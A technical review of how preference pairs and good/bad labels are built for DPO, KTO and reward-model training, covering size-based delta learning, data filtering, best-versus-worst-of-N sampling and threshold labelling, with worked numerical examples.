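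- **The source of the responses.** Including responses from the model in training gave better results than using only other models' responses.
- **The loss.** On UltraFeedback, plain DPO took an early version of the model from 55.7 to 55.2. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response raised the score to 57.3 at the best settings, though other settings of the same loss gave as little as 46.8.

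Some of the pairs needed no judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the easier prompt served as the rejected response to the original. These pairs clearly improved scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The rejected response in each pair is worse in one known way, whereas a difference between two averaged ratings could reflect any aspect of the responses.

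### Checking the labels with a second scorer

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, re-scored five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a set of coding pairs, perhaps because bugs are easier to spot than differences in helpfulness.

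A disagreement between two automatic scorers doesn't show which is wrong, and some of these pairs were nearly identical responses with no right order. To find out whether the disagreement was useful for choosing data, Djuhera and colleagues built a new collection, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They used a language model to label each prompt's topic, difficulty and clarity, then kept a pair only if

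- the prompt was clear and not very easy,
- the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and
- the chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for the coding pairs.

Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than Tülu 3's data. Llama-3.1-8B trained on these pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 with Tülu 3's data, but it did worse on coding and on IFEval. The researchers found that the filter had removed many requests for information and many reasoning problems. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and then 3,000 pairs from the depleted categories whose prompts were less clear but whose responses scored highly. The final version of UltraMix, with 190,000 pairs, raised the average to 56.0. All eight models tested scored higher with UltraMix than with Tülu 3's data, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

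Most of the gain on Llama came from the last 20,000 pairs, which the researchers added after seeing which benchmark scores were low. They then tested on the same benchmarks, so the final margin probably overstates how well the recipe would do elsewhere. Filtering alone produced a smaller dataset that was about as useful.

### Pairs that need no ratings

If one model is generally better than another, its response to any given prompt is probably better too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used this idea to replace GPT-4o's ratings, which they estimate cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting model, but generated each pair of responses with two small models and always marked the larger model's response as chosen.

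| Pairs used for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, with GPT-4o choosing | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the model being trained, with an average score of 57.5, and the 1.5B version is much worse, at 45.8. Yet training the model to prefer the 3B version's responses over the 1.5B version's worked as well as learning from models with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o's labels matched these size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and using them instead made little difference.

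The idea behind this, which Geng and colleagues call the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something as good as either. In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both the chosen and rejected responses had three headings, the average stayed at about 6.

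They also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and α is the cosine of its angle to the correct direction, so α = 1 means perfect. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. This helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

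where α_c, α_r and α₀ belong to the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. For teachers at 0.6 and 0.4 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles and the overlap is close to zero. Training must also stop in time, or the student starts to learn the teachers' errors. The proof therefore depends on the two teachers differing at random in everything except quality, which is a strong assumption about language models.

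### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute then used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that few openly available models showed their reasoning, so the developers could not assemble a varied pool of responses for a judge to rate. For 200,000 prompts, they took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

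Training a 7-billion-parameter development version on these pairs raised its average from 70.3 to 72.9, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5. This is less surprising than Geng and colleagues' own result, because Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same tests, was far better than the model in training. It still shows that a contrast between responses can help when imitating the better one hurts. The gain was uneven, as scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 58.8 to 66.3 but IFEval scores fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

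Reinforcement learning with answer checkers also worked better after DPO, reaching 74.1 compared with 71.9 without it, though each figure comes from a single run. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined size-based pairs with pairs labelled by an AI judge and found that the two kinds complemented each other. The Think experiments included no judged pairs, so they can't show whether judged pairs would have worked better for that model.

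### When style gives away the label

Two fixed models differ in more than quality. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a program which looks only at one such feature can guess the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

where p_c and p_r are the two models' rates of using it. Here that is 85%, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it. DPO can then widen the margin by learning to use headings. With a varied pool, the model that uses more headings sometimes wrote the rejected response, which weakens the clue. It does not disappear if better models really do use more headings.

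Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of the response pairs. For two other pairs of models, a classifier given only the formatting of responses to school mathematics problems scored 83% and 100% at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, where chance is 50%.

DPO on the original judged data, with responses from many models, improved OLMo2-1B by an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks. With the same prompts but responses from a fixed pair of models, the average change over several such pairs was −0.1 points. Yet the policies learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately on the fixed pairs, which suggests they had learned the clue.

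Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models in three tiers of ability, still without a judge. Three of the four models they trained did better than with fixed pairs. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All four still did much worse than with judged data.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' near-tie, which they also found on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. Curci and colleagues did not try the two Qwen 2.5 models that had worked best, and most of the models they trained were smaller. One of their pairs used the same two models as Olmo 3 Think, but with the reasoning switched off.

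Other studies suggest that model size is an unreliable label. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers on reasoning tasks. The labels were right in about 66% of the pairs with exactly one correct response, which were a minority of all pairs. In one model family, training a stronger model to prefer the 7B version's responses to the 3B version's lowered the stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

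Correct labels may not be what makes preference pairs useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses were right or wrong in all four combinations. Every combination raised accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Because the gains were small and appeared even when the labels were reversed, they may come from features of the responses other than the final answer.

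### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine both kinds of difference in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = ( σ(reward gap) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability gap + 1 )

DCRM is a ratio whose numerator grows with the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, which represents the differences worth learning. The denominator measures the total difference by adding the edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other) to the gap between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. With a reward gap of 1, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability gap of 30, DCRM is 0.0018. If the edit distance is 500 and the log-probability gap is 200, DCRM falls to 0.0003, because the same improvement comes with far more incidental change.

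Each of the 60,000 pairs contains one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B to the same prompt, and each pair was labelled in two ways. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Label | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Reward model chooses | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so its labels differed from those that always chose Gemma on about three pairs in ten. This was enough to turn a clear gain into a loss for Llama 3.2. Always choosing Gemma gave a score below the starting model's in six of eight cases across both models and all their chat tests. Huang and Goyal found that the trained models had picked up stylistic differences, such as Gemma's more frequent emojis.

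This is the most direct evidence for rating each response, since only the labels changed. Geng and colleagues made the same comparison and found almost no difference, but their two models came from one family and the judge's ratings matched the size-based label more often. A fixed label is probably safest when two models write alike and one is clearly better.

Across many datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval scores, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Huang and Goyal also used it to select pairs from several responses by each model. With responses from Gemma and Mistral, this raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because the selection had more responses to choose from. The two distance terms matter less than one would expect from the formula. With Llama 2's own responses, leaving out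 edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0%, though it lowered the scores on two other tests. Leaving out the reward gap cut the win rate to 14.8%.

### What a pair leaves out

A pair records which of two ratings was higher, but not by how much. If the averages in the example at the start of this section were Bradley-Terry rewards, people would prefer A to B 56% of the time and A to D 94% of the time, but both pairs would only label A as preferred.

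The loss doesn't use the ratings, but how much this matters depends on the rating gaps in the dataset. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a larger gap by discarding closely rated pairs before training.

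A pair also omits how high each response was rated, so DPO may push a model away from a good response or towards a bad one. Only two of the 21 datasets made the model worse, and in both, the chosen responses came from Qwen 72B and the rejected ones from Qwen 32B or 14B. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than the model's own.

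The quality of the chosen responses also mattered when it was low. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B's responses as the chosen ones helped less than their gap would predict. But once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model being trained, better ones added little. Pan and colleagues found the opposite, but mainly in an AI judge's win rates. Most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have objective answers, and this difference in evaluation may explain some of the disagreement.

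A judge may grade one prompt's responses more strictly than another's. Comparing only responses to the same prompt discards the absolute level of the ratings, which removes that difference. Anyone who keeps the absolute ratings has to assume that a 4 means the same thing on every prompt.

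## Pairs built from the best and worst of many samples

A developer can also sample every response from the model in training. The pairs are then on-policy, and the label can't depend on which model generated a response, because the same model generated both. In the most common recipe, the developer samples N responses to each prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring response (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected).

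### The five-sample recipe

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built pairs in *SimPO* by a method that later studies often copy. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, had two instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters each write five responses per prompt, and scored the responses with a ready-made reward model, PairRM, to pick the best and worst. The paper's main subject is a new loss, which replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, but the pairs work with DPO too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3%. Replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, raised it to 48.2%. Few of the pairing rules below make as much difference as changing the reward model did.

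On-policy responses can help even in small amounts. In Pan and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites two studies in which five samples per prompt were enough for large gains. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and having an AI judge score each with a whole number from 1 to 10. These scores often tie, so the developers pick one of the top responses at random and up to two of the bottom ones. They also discard any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to favor a particular length. *BEACON* (2025) uses the best and worst of 16 samples and drops a prompt if all 16 scores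 are identical. It also tests a variant that decides for each prompt when to stop sampling.

### Why take the extremes

A reward model makes most of its mistakes when two responses have similar rewards, and pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest avoids most of these comparisons. In the running example, responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −2. If each score is the true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the scorer will put A and B in the wrong order 24% of the time, but A and D only 0.2% of the time.

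In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used pairs of the best and worst samples to train better reward models, rather than policies. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". They trained a base preference model on half of the human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each post in the other half, they sampled 64 summaries and found the best and the worst through a knockout tournament judged by the base model. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of human and generated pairs.

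The table shows how often each reward model's choices matched human choices on new pairs. It also shows how often a separate judge preferred the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 to an ordinary sample.

| Training pairs | Agreement with people | Win rate of its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs from two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
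| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples per prompt, the base model labels every pair, including those it can hardly tell apart, and the new model learns its labeling errors. Using the best and worst of 64 samples gave an improvement similar to or greater than adding the other half of the human comparisons. Keeping only the pairs the base model was most confident about helped further. Stiennon and colleagues found the opposite for human labels, perhaps because a person's label is still informative when the samples are similar, while a model's often isn't.

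Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, then for very large N the best-and-worst pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on the order of some pairs. In the running example, people prefer even A to D only 98% of the time, so the bound would be 0.98 − 2ε.

The case for using the worst response as the rejected one, rather than a random response, is weaker when the pairs train a policy. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison by Khaki and colleagues in which DPO performed about equally well with either.

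A larger N also has drawbacks, because the best and worst samples become less typical of the model and their scores may come partly from the scorer's errors. Pace and colleagues looked for a decline in performance as N increased and found none up to 64, but they were training reward models, so the result may not hold for DPO.

### More samples, worse results

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the same test for DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which they first fine-tuned on conversations. They generated between 5 and 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt with each model, and also 400 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, then ran one pass of DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response in each set. The table shows length-corrected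 win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Samples per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples to five raises the win rate by 13 points, but the rate falls after 20 samples. A developer who samples 80 times as many responses as Meng and colleagues did therefore ends up with a slightly worse model. Among the other three models, Llama-3-8B's results fluctuated, Mistral-7B's declined, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose a little before declining.

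To find out which of the two extremes caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then selected seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. If a prompt's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the middle five are the responses closest to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Seven positions give 21 possible pairings, so training four models on each pairing produced 84 policies.

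Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five samples and 5 points higher than pairing the best and worst of the same 200. Pairs that were too close together did badly, with a win rate of 34.63% when μ + 2σ was the chosen response and μ + σ the rejected one. Still, none of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

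The runs with 400 samples show the pattern most clearly.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should score two standard deviations below the mean, but their results support a looser rule. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, a rejected response anywhere from that point up to the mean gives a win rate of 48% or 49% on AlpacaEval 2. Only the lowest-scoring response and those above the mean do clearly worse. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and a one-point difference is weak evidence that one choice is better.

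Choosing the rejected response closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ worked about as badly as choosing the lowest one. This adds little, because 200 samples from a normal distribution rarely include anything as low as μ − 4σ, so the response closest to that value is usually the lowest one.

These results qualify Pan and colleagues' finding that the choice of rejected response hardly matters. They had only five responses per prompt, and the worst of five is usually an ordinary bad answer. When the rejected response was chosen from hundreds of samples, the choice changed the win rate by 20 points.

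### The practical rule

A developer with few samples can't estimate μ − 2σ reliably, so Xiao and colleagues suggest a simpler procedure. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five picked at random, and the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all n. With n = 5, this is Meng and colleagues' method. Samples beyond five are used only to find a better chosen response.

Under this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, results improved similarly and then levelled off.

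Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest of five scores as an effective stand-in for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ. Using the lowest score still works because its exact position matters little.

Drawing more samples improves results modestly. With 400 samples per prompt, DPO reached 49.1% when the chosen response was the one with the highest reward and the rejected response was the one at μ − 2σ. Meng and colleagues had already reached 48.2% with five samples and the same reward model, though Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% when they ran that recipe themselves. The 3.0-point difference between the two runs is comparable to the new pairing's 3.9-point gain over Xiao and colleagues' run. On school mathematics, models trained under the practical rule scored between 75.2% and 77.3%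 whatever the number of samples, compared with 75.1% before DPO.

### Why the worst sample makes a poor rejected response

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They recorded the training loss for six pairings. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest loss but not the best win rate. When the highest-scoring response was paired with the one at μ + 2σ, the loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model could not distinguish the two.

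Their theoretical argument starts from the approximate size of the extremes. For n scores from a normal distribution and large n,

highest ≈ μ + σ √(2 log n) and lowest ≈ μ − σ √(2 log n)

The gap between the best and worst scores among n samples is about 2σ √(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. That is 3.6σ for 5 samples and 6.9σ for 400. Xiao and colleagues put this gap into DPO's log-sigmoid term, which has almost no gradient when its input is large. They conclude that the model fits statistical outliers instead of learning something general.

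The argument depends on an unstated assumption that pairs with very different scores are also easy to separate, so their margins grow quickly and their weights soon vanish. The scores alone can't produce this effect, because DPO's loss contains log-ratios, not the reward model's scores, and every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, however far apart its scores are. The loss curves suggest that the assumption is true.

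A simpler explanation may also contribute. The model rarely writes a response as bad as the worst of 400, which may break off or misread the prompt, so training against it does little to improve the model's ordinary answers. A rejected response near the mean is closer to what the model usually writes, so training against it improves those answers more.

### A ranking leaves no room for doubt

Every pair labelled by score has another problem, wherever the two responses lie in the distribution. In the running example, 73% of people prefer A to B, and the 27% who disagree keep DPO's ideal margin at 1, the true difference between the rewards. A scorer that gives A a 2 and B a 1 always ranks A first, so the ideal margin is infinite, as it is with a single human label per pair.

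*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that this holds for any β. In practice the margins stay finite because training stops, usually after one or a few passes. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore largely control how far the model moves from the reference model, which β is meant to do.

Separate reward models have the same weakness. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how their predicted preferences drift towards 100%, and adds a KL term so that the loss is lowest at a finite gap.

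For policies, the best-known remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces DPO's loss with

loss = ( r_w − r_l − 1/(2β) )²

where r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by exactly 5, and it rises again if they move further apart. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, recounts a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) adopts IPO's objective for precisely this reason, because its labels always point the same way.

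IPO has not worked as well on real models. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the best and worst of five samples, and its win rate was 20.3% with IPO and 26.8% with DPO. IPO also aims for the same gap in every pair, whether the two samples are nearly tied, like A and B, or far apart, like A and D.

### The reward that best-of-N pairs teach

If the labels contain no disagreement, it is not obvious what a model learns from them beyond the order of the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked this out in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, assuming that the scorer always ranks responses correctly.

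They begin with a slightly altered recipe. The chosen response is still the best of N samples, but the rejected one is a fresh sample, drawn independently of the N. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), had examined when a Bradley-Terry model can describe a set of comparisons, and independence of this kind makes an exact description possible. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

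r(x,y) = log( P_BoN(y|x) / P_base(y|x) ) + c(x)

P_base is the probability that the model writes y in a single attempt, P_BoN is the probability that y is the best of N attempts, and c(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A response gets a high reward if it is much more likely to be the best of N attempts than to be written in a single attempt.

To calculate P_BoN, let F(y) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N samples is y if all of them score no higher than y but not all of them score lower:

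P_BoN(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

For the running example with N = 4, this gives the following.

| Response | True reward | Probability in one sample | F | Probability of being best of 4 | Ratio | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.344 | 3.44 | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.527 | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.128 | 0.32 | −1.14 |
| D | −2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 | −4.83 |

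The learned rewards preserve the order of the true rewards, as Pukdee and colleagues prove they always do, but not the spacing. The true gaps between neighbours are 1, 1 and 2, and the learned ones are 0.67, 1.70 and 3.69. The true rewards enter the calculation only through their order, so if A's reward were 200, the learned rewards would be the same. The learned gaps depend on how common each response is.

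The gaps are finite because the altered recipe sometimes produces a pair that favours the worse response. For example, if the best of the four samples is B and the independent fifth sample is A, the pair marks B as chosen and A as rejected. Of the pairs that contain both A and B, 66% favour A, which gives log-odds of 0.67. The 66% is close to the 73% of people who prefer A only by coincidence, because it depends on chance in the sampling and not on how good people think the responses are.

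The formula also relates to DPO. Pan and colleagues showed that when β = 1 and the rejected responses are independent samples from the reference model, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the distribution of chosen responses. In this example, that policy produces A 34% of the time, B 53%, C 13% and D 0.2%. The ideal policy for the true rewards produces A 37% of the time, B 41%, C 20% and D 1%.

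In the recipes developers use in practice, the rejected response comes from the same N samples as the chosen one, and is either picked at random or the worst of them. B can then never be chosen over A, because any pair containing A comes from samples that included A, and nothing could have beaten it. Since every label for A and B favours A, no finite gap between their rewards is the best one, and the learned reward depends on whatever limits the reward model's size or its training. Pukdee and colleagues call this pairwise margin maximisation.

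They show that the practical recipes come close to their independent counterparts as N grows, provided the rewards stay within fixed bounds. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best against random, and exponentially for best against worst. This happens because, as N grows, the rejected sample rarely scores higher than the chosen one in the independent version either.

For pairs made of the best and worst samples, P_base in the formula is replaced with the probability of being the worst of N. At N = 4, the gaps in the example become 5.12, 4.13 and 4.81. A reward model with these gaps would predict that people prefer A to B more than 99% of the time.

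### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

The number of samples has two opposite effects on how easily a reward model can learn the correct order. The table shows both for the running example, using the version with an independent rejected response.

| | True value | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Gap between B and C | 1 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 6.77 |
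| Gap between C and D | 2 | 1.39 | 3.69 | 16.88 |
| Share of pairs that compare C with D | – | 11% | 3.5% | 0.007% |

The gaps widen as N grows. Wide gaps are useful because a reward model can estimate them badly and still rank the responses correctly. For large N, each additional sample adds about log( F(y) / F(y′) ) to the gap between y and a worse response y′. This is 1.10 for C and D, but only 0.11 for A and B.

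The comparisons also become less varied. With 16 samples, the chosen response is A or B in all but about 3 cases in 10,000, so only one pair in 15,000 compares C with D. In the best-against-worst version, nearly all pairs end up comparing the single best response with the single worst.

Pukdee and colleagues measure the variety with a quantity called connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the amount of disagreement on the training pairs by the amount on the pairs that matter in use. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, a reward function can fit the training pairs almost perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere. They prove that connectivity can become exponentially small as N grows in the independent version.

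DPO's results also depend on how often each comparison appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a very simple policy. DPO raised the average reward when there were equal numbers of each comparison, but with unequal numbers it reversed the order of preference and lowered the average reward below its starting value. IPO failed in the same way. A policy that could adjust each response separately would not have this problem, but a real one has to compromise between pairs, and the most frequent pairs have the most influence.

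### How many samples to draw

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce, such as those from people, because it gets more out of each pair. When labels are easy to get, as with a reward model or an AI judge, they recommend a smaller N and using the saved computation for more pairs.

The first half of this advice rests partly on the mistaken claim that a tournament can find the best of N candidates with about log₂ N comparisons. That is the number of rounds, but the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. A person who picks the best of 16 by comparing two at a time therefore makes 15 judgements, not 4, and could have labelled 15 ordinary pairs instead. A large N saves human effort only where people can pick out the best item at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

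In a synthetic experiment with 16 possible responses, larger values of N did better when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

The experiment with real text supports only part of the theory. Pukdee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to UltraFeedback prompts, treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth, and trained a small reward model to rank the responses in the same order. With few pairs, a larger N again helped, and pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one. With many pairs, these differences disappeared, but a small N never did better than a large one. However, training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses.

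They also tested whether changing how often responses of different quality are sampled helps. By their analysis, the gap between two responses grows faster when the model often writes responses of intermediate quality. They therefore expected mediocre responses to help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones in safety data. Using 512 pairs and N = 4, they made responses around the 15th percentile of scores more common, and accuracy on safety comparisons improved. Making responses around the 85th percentile more common reduced it substantially. On school mathematics, accuracy rose when they made mid-range responses less common. This result is easier to reconcile with the theory afterwards than to predict from it.

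These results concern the reward function, and Pukdee and colleagues leave open how the effects carry over to a trained policy. They also assume a scorer that never errs, which removes the main advantage that Pace and colleagues found in pairing extremes. The difference between reward and policy is large for DPO, because a policy can order the pairs correctly by implicit reward without becoming likely to write the better response. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

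## Good and bad labels made by cutting scores at a threshold

A developer can get KTO's labels from a scorer by choosing a threshold and marking responses at or above it as good and the rest as bad. This is harder to get right than making pairs. The two responses in a pair share the baseline β log Z(x), which cancels when DPO compares them. KTO's labels apply to single responses, so the developer must decide what score counts as good, and the right threshold changes from prompt to prompt.

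### One threshold for two prompts

In the running example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −2, and the baseline is 0.68 at β = 1. Suppose a second prompt has responses E, F, G and H, with the same four probabilities under the reference model but rewards of 5, 4, 3 and 1, each 3 points higher. The second prompt may be easier, or the scorer may rate responses of the same quality higher on it. Adding a constant to every reward raises the baseline by the same amount, here to 3.68, so the ideal policy gives E the same probability as A, F the same as B, and so on.

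The median of all eight scores is 1.5. The table compares a cut at that median with two alternatives.

| Response | Score | Ideal policy | Median of all scores | Mean for the prompt | Top two and bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | more likely | good | good | discarded |
| B | 1 | more likely | bad (wrong) | good | discarded |
| C | 0 | less likely | bad | bad | bad |
| D | −2 | less likely | bad | bad | bad |
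| E | 5 | more likely | good | good | good |
| F | 4 | more likely | good | good | good |
| G | 3 | less likely | good (wrong) | bad | discarded |
| H | 1 | less likely | bad | bad | discarded |

The median mislabels B and G, and no other single threshold makes fewer than two mistakes. B and H have the same score, but B should gain probability and H should lose it. KTO would lower B's probability and raise G's at every step in which they appear. Its reference point cannot correct this, because it affects only the size of a step and is the same for the whole batch. Pairs formed within each prompt are unaffected, since E outscores F by the same amount that A outscores B.

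Cutting at each prompt's mean score, 0.25 and 3.25 here, gets all eight labels right. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a similar rule, which labels a response good if its score reaches a baseline for its prompt, typically the average reward. But the average reward under the reference model is lower than β log Z(x) unless all the rewards are equal, in which case the two match. At β = 0.5, β log Z(x) rises to 1.04 and 4.04 for the two prompts, just above the scores of B and F, but the mean still marks both as good. With few samples, the mean can also mark a good response as bad. If the first prompt's four samples happen to be A, A, A and B, their mean is 1.75, and B is labeled bad even though it is good at the original β. The method also needs several scored responses per prompt, which the developer could have used to make pairs instead.

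The third method labels only the highest and lowest scores and discards the middle. All four of its labels are right, but both good responses come from the second prompt and both bad ones from the first, so the training data has no good response to the first prompt, which has the lower scores. The thresholds must also be strict, because labeling scores of 3 and above as good and 1 and below as bad would include B and G again, with the wrong labels.

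### Weighting by distance from the threshold

Ethayarajh and colleagues briefly suggest using scores with KTO by labeling responses good or bad at a threshold and giving more weight to those with extreme scores. They do not test the idea or explain how to choose the threshold.

Bai and colleagues developed a similar approach, threshold-guided optimisation. They replace the baseline β log Z(x) with one threshold τ for all prompts, usually the median score. With s for the score and r for the log-ratio, the loss for one response is

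−w log σ(βr) if s is at least τ

−w log σ(−βr) if s is below τ

where w = 1 + c|s − τ|

Apart from the weight, this loss is close to KTO with the reference point fixed at zero and log σ as the value function. When KTO was used to train a language model, it scored 11 points lower on school mathematics with that value function, so the loss may not transfer well to text.

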